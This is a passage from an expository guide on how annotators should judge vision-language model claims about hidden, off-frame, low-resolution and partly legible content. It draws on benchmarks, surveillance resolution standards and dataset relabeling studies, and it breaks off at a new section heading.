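Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Amodal Segmentation*, measured how well people agree about hidden parts. Five to seven annotators outlined the objects and other regions in each of 500 photographs, including the parts that other things covered. Two outlines matched if the area they shared was at least half of the area they covered together. The researchers scored each pair of annotators from 0 to 1 according to how many of their outlines matched. The median score was 0.723 with the hidden parts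 and 0.756 for the visible parts alone. An older set of outlines of the same photographs, made under looser instructions and without hidden parts, scored 0.425. Looser instructions thus seem to have reduced agreement far more than hidden parts did.

But two outlines can count as a match even when they disagree about the hidden part of an object. On average, 21% of a region was hidden. If two annotators traced the visible 79% identically and drew the rest in completely different places, their outlines would still share about 65% of their combined area, enough for a match. Zhu and colleagues also report more disagreement when an object was heavily covered or had many movable parts.

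Annotators may agree strongly about a hidden part because they share an expectation, even though none of them saw it. In one study, annotators had to name every region, and the researchers found that this made the outlines more consistent. Two people who have both written "person" probably expect the legs to be in much the same place. Annotators may all accept a claim about a man's hidden legs for the same reason, and measuring inter-annotator agreement alone will not reveal this.

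The quality checks in the same study are worth copying. Reviewers sent back obvious errors, such as a missing foreground object, but left the exact position of hidden edges to each annotator's judgment. Annotators also had instructions not to continue an outline past the edge of the picture, where they had no covering object to guide them.

Vision-language models seem to make a similar mistake. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asked models whether a part of an object was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Models often reported that an essential part was visible when it had been removed from the image. Annotators who check a caption with this mistake may also expect the part to be there, so asking them to point to it is safer than asking whether the object has it.

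Similarly, Intraub and Richardson found more than 30 years ago that people remember a photographed scene as extending beyond the edges of the photo, an error now known as boundary extension. *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory* lists more than a dozen replications. It also describes the opposite error, in which people remember a wide-angle picture as narrower than it was.

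Boundary extension, or remembering a picture as wider than it was, can occur within moments. In a task described in *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients*, participants saw a close-up for a quarter of a second, then a changing pattern for another quarter of a second, then the same close-up again. They had to say whether the second picture was closer up, farther away or the same. People who remember the first picture as wider than it was will tend to answer "closer up" instead of "the same". Blazhenkova (2017), in *Boundary Extension in Face Processing*, describes the error as confident and also found it with cropped photographs of faces.

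*Prediction Beyond the Borders* explains the error in two stages. While looking at the picture, people work out how the scene probably continues. Later they mistake some of that continuation for something they saw. The error does not occur while the picture is in view, because people can see where it ends.

These experiments tested memory rather than annotation, but they suggest that the image should stay on the screen next to the claim. Annotators who have to scroll away from the image to reach the list of claims answer partly from memory.

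### Negative claims

Showing that something is absent takes more evidence than showing that it is present. One visible pedestrian proves that someone is in the street, but to prove that no one is, a photograph would have to show the whole street clearly enough for any person to be visible.

"No people are visible" is a claim about the picture, so an annotator can check it by searching the picture. "The street is empty" also covers the street beyond the frame and the space behind any parked vans. A visible pedestrian shows that this claim is false, but a photograph without pedestrians usually doesn't settle whether it is true. Some annotators will naturally read the sentence as describing only the visible stretch, so the guidelines need to specify which reading applies. The literal reading seems safer if blind people will rely on the descriptions, since someone who hears that a street is empty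 may act on it.

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the difference between "visible" and "present". A model can label a claim visibly true or visibly false, or abstain. For example, one photograph does not show a laundry basket, and the question is "Is the laundry basket visible in this photo?" The correct label is "visibly false", because a careful person could confidently answer no. The photograph may not settle the separate question of whether there is a basket elsewhere in the room.

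Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, made the same distinction with computer-generated rooms where they placed one object in front of another, the target. They counted the target as fully hidden once less than 5% of it remained visible. Questions about whether it was visible still had an answer, but the correct response to questions about its position, depth or size became "Cannot determine". For partly hidden targets, they kept a question only if human reviewers could reliably recover the answer from the visible part. A guideline author could use the same test to decide whether the visible part of an object is enough to judge a claim about it.

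Negative wording also causes plain mistakes. In *VB*, the label always applies to the claim as worded, so if a serial number is too blurred to read, "The serial number is unreadable" is true. An annotator in a hurry may mark it false because the number cannot be read. Models have the same trouble. Tripathi paired each question with a version that reversed the claim. When GPT-4o answered the original correctly, it also answered the reversed version correctly 89% of the time, but the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did so only 18% of the time. Some of that gap may come from formatting, since Qwen3-VL-8B often produced answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.

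### Four questions, and a man behind a counter

An annotator can work through a claim about something out of view in four steps:

1. **What is visible?** Count only what you could draw a box around. For a negative claim, also note how much of the place the picture shows.
2. **What does the visible part imply?** Name the clue. If you can't name one, you are relying on a general expectation.
3. **Which alternatives remain?** Look for ordinary situations that would produce the same picture but make the claim false.
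4. **Which label follows?** If no ordinary alternative remains, the claim is true. If the picture rules the claim out, it is false. Otherwise it is open, and its warrant depends on how strongly the clue favors the claim over the alternatives.

The word "ordinary" is necessary in the third step. The car behind the hedge could be a film prop with no lower half. If annotators had to consider such possibilities, they could never label a claim about a partly hidden object as true.

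Suppose a photograph shows a man behind a wooden shop counter. He is visible from the waist up, with shelves behind him and nobody else in the picture. The caption reads "A man in trousers is standing alone in the shop."

| Claim | Visible clue | Ordinary alternatives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is wearing trousers | None below the waist; a casual shirt above it | Shorts | Open, weak warrant |
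| He is standing | His upper body is upright and well above the counter | Sitting on a tall stool | Open, strong warrant |
| He is alone in the shop | Nobody else is in the picture | A customer or colleague outside the frame, or the photographer | Open, no warrant |

The trousers are probably there, since most men in shops wear them. But an annotator would expect the same of almost any man in any photograph, so this picture adds little. A suit jacket and tie would be a real clue and would justify strong warrant. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on ClueProbe's Guessable questions. On average, the content of the answer fitted the clue on 76.8% of questions when the model had the video, and on 47.6% when it had only the question. General expectations can therefore make a caption right about a hidden thing even if the model made little use of the image.

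Careful annotators are most likely to disagree about the claim "standing", even when none of them has misread the photograph. Someone who has worked a till while sitting on a stool will immediately consider that the person might be seated, while someone else may never think of it and label the claim true. If a project has many pictures of people behind counters and desks, its guidelines should specify whether a seat counts as an ordinary alternative.

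"Alone" is the weakest of the three because it means that nobody else is anywhere in the shop. Somebody probably held the camera, which is a reason to doubt it. A customer's reflection in a mirror would contradict it. A picture from a security camera that covers the entire sales floor would support it much better, although a colleague could still be in the stockroom. The narrower claim "Nobody else is visible" would be true.

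Small changes to the scene can also settle a claim. If the counter were made of clear glass, the annotator could see the man's legs and label the first two claims true or false. Tripathi instructs models to treat frosted glass, but not clear glass, as blocking the view.

With the wooden counter, the caption contains no hallucinations under the narrow definition and three under a strict version of the wide one.

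### Benchmarks of questions the image cannot answer

Much of the research on hidden things uses questions instead of captions. Researchers write a question that cannot be answered from the image and check whether the model's response identifies it as unanswerable. The same labeling problem arises, because somebody has to decide which questions qualify.

*HaloQuest*, an early example by Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), included 1,590 questions with "insufficient context", meaning that the image alone gives no definite answer. Examples include how many wheels are on the back side of a camper and what color a woman's shoes are when they are out of view. The reference answers are all versions of "we can't tell". Most people would guess that the camper has the same number of wheels on both sides, but the reference answers exclude that inference. Reviewers also flagged ambiguous answers so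 that every question had a clear solution, which probably removed many of the borderline cases that annotators find hardest. Ten of the 13 open models answered fewer than 10% of the insufficient-context questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 91% on the images without people.

Later benchmarks are larger, but their selection methods affect the results. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 unanswerable questions and found that 28 models declined to answer only 21.3% of the time on average. But it kept a question only if at least three of five strong models tried to answer it, so the low rate is a poor guide to how often models decline in ordinary use.

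*MoHoBench* has no separate category for hidden things. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added one that covers hidden regions, content outside the frame and uncertain physical relations. In *MMOOC*, a question counts as unanswerable only if the image is insufficient "even when combined with general world knowledge", but Tripathi's instructions for *VB* forbid the use of world knowledge. "Is the man behind the counter wearing trousers?" is therefore clearly undecidable in *VB* but debatable in *MMOOC*, where an annotator could argue that world knowledge makes "yes" reliable enough.

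The new category was among the hardest for the 18 models in *MMOOC*, but scores depended heavily on the question format. On a scale that combines how often a model declines with how well it explains why, Gemma-4-31B scored about 35 on yes-or-no questions, 41 on open questions and 89 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that the listed options give the model a hint.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found an even larger effect of this kind using unedited photographs that lacked the evidence for an answer. When simply asked the questions, three closed models declined to answer 16.3% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether each question was answerable, they correctly said no for 94.9% of the unanswerable ones, but wrongly said no for about a third of the answerable ones. A caption that states a hidden detail as fact is therefore weak evidence that the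 model could not have recognized that the image didn't show it.

A refusal also does not show that a model detected what was missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small models questions from *MoHoBench* with different instructions. An instruction to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points, and one to refuse anything that "should not be answered", with no reason given, raised them by 18 to 41 points. The researchers therefore labeled each refusal by whether the model cited missing evidence, safety or no reason. Annotators should do the same, and check whether the answer identifies what the image does not show.

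Models also seem to detect missing information more easily when its cause is visible. In the simulated physics scenes of *TRAPSBench* (2026), models declined to answer 27.0% of the time when an object visibly blocked the view, but only 4.9% of the time when the missing information was less obvious. Models may overlook the edge of a photograph for a similar reason, though the benchmark did not test that.

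Most of these benchmarks sort questions into answerable and unanswerable, so the dog behind the van and the café beyond the frame get the same label. ClueProbe's Guessable level separates them and reveals a weakness in recent models that two levels would miss. When asked for a brief answer, GPT-6.1 Terra usually stated the likely answer as fact, and it gave a correct, suitably hedged guess on only 3.3% of Guessable questions. That rose to 49.8% when the instructions explicitly allowed a guess.

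The choice of labels also affects what a model learns. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 546 questions, 147 of them Guessable. One copy learned to refuse both Guessable and Unanswerable questions. It then refused 91.6% of the Guessable questions in the benchmark, and its refusals of Answerable questions rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. The other copy learned to answer Guessable questions with "probably" and the visible clue. Its rate of appropriate guesses rose from 1.6% to 40.4%, and it refused Answerable questions no more often than before.

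## Judging small, distant and blurred details

Some details are in full view but too small or too blurred to identify with confidence. Suppose a street photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, and the caption mentions "a brown dog at the crossing". In the original file the dog is 60 pixels tall, and an annotator who enlarges it can make out ears, legs and a collar. The model received a copy 800 pixels wide, in which the dog is 12 pixels tall and looks like a brown patch. The annotator's browser fits the photograph into a window 1,000 pixels wide, where the dog is 15 pixels tall. An annotator could reasonably label the claim true after seeing the original and open after seeing either smaller version.

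### Which version of the image counts

To measure truthfulness, annotators should judge the claim against the original file, enlarged as far as it helps. People who read the caption want to know whether there was a dog, and the smaller copy exists only because of how the software processes files. The size of the annotator's window shouldn't affect the label. Marking "dog" as unsupported is an annotation error if the annotator would change the label after zooming in. The guidelines should require annotators to open small details at full size. They should also forbid AI sharpening tools, which can add details that the camera never recorded.

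The right standard for measuring guessing is the copy of the image that the model received. If that copy shows only a brown patch, the model had no good basis for answering "dog", even if the original image shows a dog. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the original shows the reference world and the copy is the model's view of it.

| | The original shows a dog | The original shows a suitcase |
|---|---|---|
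| **The copy seems to show a dog** | True and supported | False, but the copy was misleading |
| **The copy shows only a brown patch** | Lucky guess | False guess |

If a model guesses that an unclear shape is a dog and the original image confirms it, the claim should count as true in a truthfulness score, because calling it a hallucination would wrongly imply that there was no dog. The claim should still count against the model in a score for guessing, since the same habit will produce false claims about other pictures. If the original images confirm 60 out of 100 such guesses, the model made 40 false claims as confidently as the 60 true ones.

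A model may be able to use patterns in 12 pixels that a person can't see, so people can't always tell what a copy contains. One way to check is to replace the dog in the original with a brown suitcase, shrink the picture again and ask for a new caption. If the new caption still includes a dog, the model probably inferred it from the street scene. If the captions reliably match such edits across many pictures, the copies contained evidence that the annotators missed.

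Annotators also need to know which version of the picture the model received, because models handle large pictures differently. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, shrank every picture to fit within 336 by 336 pixels. Many later models cut a large picture into tiles and process them along with a small view of the whole, or accept a larger picture up to some limit. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could also crop and enlarge parts of a picture while answering. If a model like this enlarges the crossing before it mentions the dog, the fact that the dog is only a brown patch in the first view is not evidence that the model guessed. Developers should save the resized copy and every crop with the caption, since annotators cannot reconstruct them afterward.

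### How other fields tie claims to resolution

Military observers, satellite analysts and security staff have long had to decide which claims an image can support. Their rules specify how much detail different kinds of claims require.

The oldest of these rules still in wide use comes from John Johnson, who worked on military night-vision equipment. In 1958 he measured detail in cycles, each made up of one dark bar and one light bar, and worked out how many cycles an observer must be able to resolve across a target. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the cycle counts that gave a group of observers a 50% chance of success. The last column gives the minimum number of pixels, since each cycle takes at least two.

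| Task | Cycles across the target | Pixels, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of military interest is there | 1.0 | 2 |
| Orientation: which way it is facing | 1.4 | 3 |
| Recognition: it is a tank and not a jeep | 4.0 | 8 |
| Identification: which kind of tank it is | 6.4 | 13 |

A later version, from 1974, gives the probability of success at other resolutions. If r is the number of cycles across the target divided by the number needed for a 50% chance, an observer with unlimited time succeeds with probability

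P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

The probability is about 11% with half the required cycles and about 94% with twice the required number. A vehicle therefore goes from rarely recognized at 4 pixels to nearly always recognized at 16. Even careful annotators can be expected to disagree about a vehicle in the middle of that range.

The exact numbers are less dependable. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1969 study in which individual success at recognizing letters and numbers ranged from 50% to 97%. Other studies found that observers identified vehicles better against foliage than against sand, and that recognizing one type of aircraft depended on seeing its engine intakes. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest detail an imaging system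 can resolve. They give the same prediction for two pictures with the same finest detail, even if coarser shapes are much clearer in one.

Analysts of aerial and satellite images use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which rates an image by the tasks an analyst can perform with it. According to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997), the scale was developed because resolution and other simple physical measures did not adequately predict what analysts could learn from an image. The IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* defines ten levels. At level 0 the image is too poor or obscured to interpret. At level 2 an analyst can just detect a large building, at level 6 identify a car as a sedan or a station wagon, and at level 8 identify windshield wipers. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*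 also gives each level a ground resolved distance, roughly the smallest gap at which two objects on the ground still look separate. For level 6 it is 0.40 to 0.75 meters.

If an image contains no cars, the analyst has to imagine one and estimate whether its type would be visible. Annotators could use the same method for claims about absence. Before accepting "The driver isn't wearing glasses", they should ask whether glasses would be visible given how sharp the picture is, and treat the claim as unsettled if they wouldn't be.

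The rule closest to ordinary photographs of people comes from video surveillance. The international standard *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (IEC, 2025) sets levels in pixels per meter, measured at the distance of the person or object. Its seven levels replaced the 2014 levels in October 2025. The camera maker Axis describes both sets in *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025) and *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026).

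| Pixels per meter | 2025 level | What a viewer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Overview | Whether an object is moving |
| 40 | Outline | Which way it is moving |
| 80 | Discern | Whether it is a person, a vehicle or an animal |
| 125 | Perceive | Objects and movements, but no gender or characteristics |
| 250 | Characterize | Type of person, gait and behavior |
| 500 | Validate | Whether it is a particular known person |
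| 1,500 | Scrutinize | Who it is, with high certainty |

The 2014 edition set lower thresholds. It specified about 63 pixels per meter for seeing distinctive clothing, 125 for recognizing someone seen before and 250 for identifying an individual. Michael Meissner, who led the revision, explains in *IEC 62676-4 newly released, including application guidelines* (2025) that the old standard defined the 250 level as identification "beyond reasonable doubt", which forensic experts consider impossible from video. The new top level is based on the quality of passport photographs.

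Both sets of levels help people choose and install cameras, so they are only a rough guide to judging a finished picture. Axis warns that lighting, optics, compression and the viewer's screen also matter, and that the levels apply to human viewers, not software. A blurred picture can have many pixels but little detail. Enlarging a file from 1,000 to 4,000 pixels wide quadruples the pixels per meter but adds no detail.

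### A person at 96 pixels per meter

Suppose a photograph is 1,920 pixels wide and shows a person standing where the visible scene is 20 meters across. That gives 96 pixels per meter, so a person 1.7 meters tall is about 163 pixels high and a face 16 centimeters wide is about 15 pixels wide. At 96 pixels per meter, the photograph is above the 2025 level for telling people from vehicles and animals, but below the next level.

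| Claim | What the levels suggest | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| "A person is by the gate" | Possible from 80 | True |
| "The person has a red coat" | Possible under the 2014 levels, not promised by the 2025 ones | True if the coat is visibly red |
| "The person is a woman" | Not possible even at 125, under the 2025 levels | Open |
| "The person is smiling" | Not listed, but the face is only 15 pixels wide | Open |
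| "This is the man from the previous photo" | 125 in 2014, 500 in 2025 | Open |
| "This is the mayor" | 250 in 2014, 1,500 in 2025 | Open |

The two editions disagree about the coat, so the annotator has to check the image. A coat half a meter wide covers about 48 pixels, which should be enough to show a solid color in good light. A small badge on the coat might cover too few pixels to make out. As with hidden things, a visible clue can support an open claim, for instance if the supposed mayor is standing at a podium with the town's coat of arms.

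The same camera would have to capture a strip only 1.28 meters wide to reach 1,500 pixels per meter. Captions that name a distant person therefore nearly always rely on something other than the face.

The version of the image also matters. In a browser window 960 pixels wide, the density falls to 48 pixels per meter, below the level needed to tell a person from an animal. LLaVA-1.5 would have received a copy with about 17 pixels per meter, in which the face was less than 3 pixels wide. If it had described the person as smiling, the original would not have settled whether the claim was true, and the model would almost certainly have been guessing from its copy.

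Guidelines that use such numbers need to specify what annotators should measure. A face 96 pixels wide has a density of 600 pixels per meter, enough for a viewer to check whether it belongs to a known person.

### What annotators found when they looked again

Many small objects are easy to identify once someone has noticed them. The best evidence comes from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, September 2026), which relabeled pictures from four datasets that researchers use to test object detectors, programs that find objects and draw boxes around them. COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs, while KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes. For COCO, the new labels cover 5,000 pictures and 80 classes of object.

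The work had four stages:

1. **Points.** Annotators looked for one class at a time and marked every possible example, including doubtful ones. Three people did this in turn, each adding what the earlier ones had missed.
2. **Boxes.** One annotator drew a tight box around each marked object, and a second checked or corrected it. Experts then reviewed the boxes and looked for missing objects.
3. **Classes.** At least 11 annotators looked at each box. The form proposed the class from the first stage, and annotators could accept it, choose another or press "can't solve".
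4. **Corrections.** Some boxes got a second round of 11 answers, and boxes that still had a "can't solve" vote got a third. Experts merged duplicate boxes along with their votes, which brought some objects to 44 answers. The researchers also adjusted the results for a tendency to accept the proposed class.

Each object gets a soft label, which is the share of answers for each class. One object in COCO got 73% "can't solve", 19% "cup" and 7% "bottle".

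"Can't solve" has the same weakness as the "unsure" labels in captioning projects. Annotators were supposed to press it if they were unsure, but it also covered objects outside the dataset's list of classes. A high share of "can't solve" answers may therefore mean that the object is blurred, or that it is clearly a teapot but the dataset has no teapot class.

To compare the new labels with the old, Penquitt and colleagues kept only objects for which one class had more than half of the answers. Even so, the number of labeled objects rose by 40% in COCO (from 36,781 to 51,487), 60% in KITTI, 8.6% in Pascal VOC and 5.1% in Cityscapes. The researchers counted an object as missing from the old labels if its box barely overlapped any old box. For COCO, the number of missing objects depends heavily on the minimum size and on the probability, meaning the share of answers for the leading class after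 the adjustment.

| Minimum height of the object | Probability of at least 0.5 | Probability of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,219 | 11,855 |
| 25 pixels | 7,224 | 5,949 |
| 40 pixels | 3,182 | 2,685 |

With both stricter limits, the number of missing objects falls from 16,219 to 2,685. Size accounts for most of the drop, because the 40-pixel limit alone removes about 80% of the missing objects, while the higher probability limit alone removes about 27%.

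The table also shows that small objects are not necessarily doubtful. Of the missing objects less than 40 pixels high, about 70% had a probability of at least 0.8, compared with 84% of the larger ones. These shares exclude objects on which no majority agreed, so they make small objects look somewhat clearer than they are. Even so, labeling every claim about a tiny object "open" would discard thousands of claims that most annotators can settle.

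Not all of the missing objects are mistakes in the old labels, because COCO often uses one large box for a crowd, whereas the new annotators boxed each member separately. Expert reviewers of 600 COCO pictures judged that the old labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects, while the comparison above implies nearly a third. The experts may have been stricter about what counts as a visible object, or their sample may have contained fewer crowds.

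The new labels are incomplete too. The experts estimated that they missed 6.1% of the objects in COCO. A manual review of 3,057 old boxes with no counterpart in the new labels accepted 2,037 as real objects.

Incomplete labels can distort automatic measures of hallucination that compare a caption with a list of objects in the picture. If the list omits a distant car, a model that correctly mentions the car appears to have invented it. Something similar happened to object detectors on KITTI. The score of Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any object named in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the new labels, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's old labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. If a small object isn't on the list, someone should look for it in the original picture before counting it as hallucinated.

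A soft label is also only a rough guide to any one object. Three experts estimated the probability that the proposed class was correct for about 200 objects in COCO. They considered the class clearly correct for 99 objects, but the crowd's soft label was below 0.25 for 7 of these. On average, the soft labels followed the experts' views fairly well. The mean soft label was 0.74 for classes the experts considered clearly correct, 0.42 for doubtful ones and 0.17 for wrong ones.

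### Annotators tend to accept what they are offered

In the third stage, annotators judged whether an object belonged to a proposed class, such as cup, and they may have agreed too easily. To measure this, Penquitt and colleagues had 11 other annotators label a sample of the same objects without a proposed class. The sample contained 1,000 objects from each dataset or, for COCO, 1,000 from each broad group of classes.

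| Objects | Chose the class without a proposal | Chose the class with a proposal | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

The proposal made a large difference for kitchen items, but the researchers could not establish that it made any for KITTI. They attribute such differences to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. A small white object on a shelf could be a cup or a bowl, so a proposal can influence the decision, but few things look like a person. The statistical adjustment reduced the gap for kitchen items from 16.8 to 7.2 percentage points, so some of the bias remains in the published labels.

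Hallucination annotators work under similar conditions, since they read a possible answer in the caption before they look at the image. An annotator who reads "a cup on the shelf" and then sees a white blur is likely to take it for a cup. This would hide hallucinations, most often for small objects with several plausible names.

A simple check is to show some annotators the same part of the picture without the caption and ask what it contains. If 9 out of 10 people accept "cup" when they read it in the caption, but only 4 out of 10 name it unprompted, the claim has weaker support than the first result suggests. In the re-annotation, annotators took about twice as long to answer without a proposed label, so a project may want to limit this check to a sample of small or blurred objects. Annotators should be free to give a general answer such as "some kind of container".

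### Leaving doubtful objects out of the score

Older detection datasets had ways to avoid penalizing a program for objects that people could not label reliably. KITTI has "don't care" regions, often far from the camera, in which annotators did not label individual objects. Pascal VOC marks some objects as "difficult", and COCO has boxes for crowds. The Caltech Pedestrian dataset, introduced in 2009, had a separate label, "Person?", for figures that might or might not be pedestrians. Evaluators did not count detecting one of these figures as a success or a false alarm, or missing one as an error.

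Such rules can change the result substantially. The re-annotation of KITTI's training pictures found 17,371 missing objects, but only 4,933 of them were outside the "don't care" regions. Most of the apparent omissions were therefore in places that the original annotators had deliberately left unlabeled.

Saito and colleagues already apply a similar rule to captions, excluding "unknown" sentences from HalDec-Bench. If a project applied such a rule to a dark upright shape at the end of a street, calling it "a person in the distance" would count neither for nor against the model.

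But some claims about an ignored region should still be scored. A pedestrian detector can only report a pedestrian there, while a caption may describe the dark shape as a policeman with a rifle. The guidelines should list the readings that annotators consider possible, such as "person" and "post", and exempt only those from scoring. Annotators would still label the policeman and the rifle as open claims with no warrant, and they could mark a claim that the shape is an elephant as false.

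## Judging readings of partly legible text and of charts

To read a sign or a bar chart, a model has to turn marks into letters or numbers. People do the same, and they fill in missing letters much as they fill in the hidden parts of objects. If a lamp post hides one letter of a shop sign, leaving "BAK", a gap and "RY", most people will read "BAKERY".

Annotators need to know whether each letter is visible or inferred. On this sign, B, A, K, R and Y are visible, and the E can be inferred because BAKERY is the only common word that fits. The model is guessing if it adds that the faded line below says "SINCE 1950" when the annotator sees only gray smudges there.

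The label also depends on the model's task. In a caption, "The sign says BAKERY" is true because no other ordinary word fits. If the task was to copy only the visible letters, including the hidden E without marking it is an error. Context helps less with names. If the post hides the letter between "JANS" and "N", the surname could be Jansen or Janson, so "The sign says JANSEN" is open.

### How editors mark damaged text

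Editors of inscriptions and papyri have long had to show readers which letters survive and which they added. In 1931, classicists meeting in Leiden agreed on a shared set of signs, now known as the Leiden conventions. The Text Encoding Initiative, which maintains a standard for digital text encoding, has tags that serve similar purposes. The last column of the table adapts both systems to a model's transcription.

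| State of the letter | Leiden sign | Tag | Label for the model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Plain letter | None, or "damage" | True or false |
| Partly legible | Dot under the letter | "unclear" | True if only one letter fits, false if the marks rule it out, otherwise open |
| Lost, but the editor can restore it | Square brackets, as in BAK[E]RY | "supplied" | True if context leaves one ordinary reading, otherwise open |
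| Lost, and nobody can restore it | One dot for each letter | "gap" | Open, unless the space rules the reading out |

The "damage" tag is for damaged text that an editor can still read with confidence. Annotators should likewise distinguish damaged text from doubtful text, because a scratched or faded sign is not doubtful if every letter is still recognizable.

The Leiden practice of using one dot per letter is also worth copying, since the length of a gap can rule out a reading. If the faded line under "BAKERY" has room for about five letters, the picture contradicts the reading "ESTABLISHED 1950", even though nobody can read the line.

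Other Leiden symbols mark corrections. If a sign reads "RESTARANT", an editor can print RESTA⟨U⟩RANT, which shows both the original spelling and the missing letter. A model that writes "RESTAURANT" has described the business correctly but transcribed the sign incorrectly. Guidelines should specify whether the annotator is judging the description or the transcription.

Annotators don't need to learn these signs, because a form could display the model's text one character at a time and let them mark only the characters that are unclear, supplied or guessed. They should write down their own reading before they see the model's, since the experiment with cups and other kitchen items showed that people readily accept a proposed answer.

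### A plate with an 8 or a B

Suppose a blurred license plate has six characters. Five are clear, and the third could be an 8 or a B. The model reads the plate as "KLB407".

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The plate begins with KL | True | Both letters are clear |
| The third character is an 8 or a B | True | The marks fit both and nothing else |
| The third character is a B | Open, weak warrant | The marks fit an 8 equally well |
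| The plate reads KLB407 | Open, weak warrant | The whole reading depends on the third character |
| The plate reads KLM407 | False | The marks rule out an M |

Context might settle the third character. If the plate shows the name of a region where standard plates have three letters followed by three digits, the format rules out the 8 and the visible marks rule out every letter except B. The reading is then true, provided the guidelines let annotators use this knowledge and custom plates in that region follow the same format. If owners there can choose any combination, an 8 is still an ordinary alternative and the claim stays open, though it is better supported.

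Each doubtful character on a license plate multiplies the number of possible readings. If two characters could each be an 8 or a B, there are four possible plates, and a model that names one without hedging has probably named the wrong car. Character-level scores hide this error, because a reading with one wrong character out of six scores 83% even though it identifies a different car.

The best answer here is "KL8407 or KLB407". "KL?407" is also correct but less useful, because it leaves out that the third character is either an 8 or a B. A label scheme that accepts only a complete plate or a refusal can't give credit to either answer.

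### Filling in text that nobody can read

Researchers have tested how models handle damaged text by damaging it themselves, so that they know which characters remain legible. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built KIE-HVQA, a benchmark with 400 test items based on receipts, identity cards and other documents. They blurred or covered parts of the answers and sorted the characters into three groups: clear, partly hidden but recognizable to a person, and unrecognizable. A model should copy characters in the first two groups and leave a blank for those in the third. In their example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and a completely hidden "ti", so the correct output is "Beau", a gap and "ful".

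This rule is stricter than the Leiden conventions, which would let an editor restore the missing letters in "Beau[ti]ful". It suits identity numbers, because a reader can identify each digit only from its visible marks. For ordinary words, it treats safe inferences as errors, such as an inferred E in "BAKERY", which it would count as a hallucination.

GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. A much smaller model that He and colleagues trained on this task reached 58.1. The scores measure how closely the output matches the reference text, so they are not hallucination rates. GPT-4o did worse on clear characters (22.8) than on unclear ones (36.1), which is hard to explain if the benchmark mainly measures reading. Answers in an unexpected format may account for some of the low scores.

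The training results support labeling characters by legibility. When the researchers rewarded the model only for the final answer, it scored 54.1 on unclear characters. Rewarding clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer separately raised that score to 61.3.

As with questions about hidden things, models recognize far more problems when told to look for them. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,600 tasks that were impossible as stated and 200 that were possible. The impossible tasks included questions about blurred or covered text, but also ones with false premises or missing information.

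| Model and instruction | Impossible tasks it recognized | Possible tasks it refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no instruction to check | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, told to check first | 84.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, told to check first | 96.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o, told to check first | 81.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, told to check only if needed | 61.3% | 2.5% |

These rates combine eight kinds of problem, so they do not show how often the models recognize illegible text. A model may also correctly refuse a task but give the wrong reason. When told to check first, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the impossible tasks but gave the right reason for only 7.3%, so annotators should check the stated reason here too.

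Telling a model not to guess does not always stop it from guessing. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared text-reading systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, which survive as poor microfilm scans. They told each model that accepted free-form instructions not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. In one area with no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models shown in the paper still wrote plausible words.

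Different models wrote different words for the same area. An annotator can treat such disagreement as a warning sign, because if three models produce three different words for one smudge, at least two are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that a reading is correct, since the models may all be producing text that is typical of that kind of document.

Gardella and colleagues also found models adding names to lists and replacing one person's name with another's, often where the print was clear. They give examples but no counts, so the frequency of these errors is unknown. The usual measure, character error rate, would not reveal it. The best model's error rate was only 1.7% on the median page, but that figure counts a wrong letter in a surname the same as a misplaced comma.

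Under one definition, only plausible text that the image does not support or that it contradicts is a "hallucination", and a model that mistakes a blurred "e" for a "c" makes a recognition error. By that definition, reading an 8 as a B is also a recognition error. The distinction may help a developer find the cause, but both kinds of error can give a reader the wrong plate or name, so both should count in a truthfulness score.

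### Changing text that anyone can read

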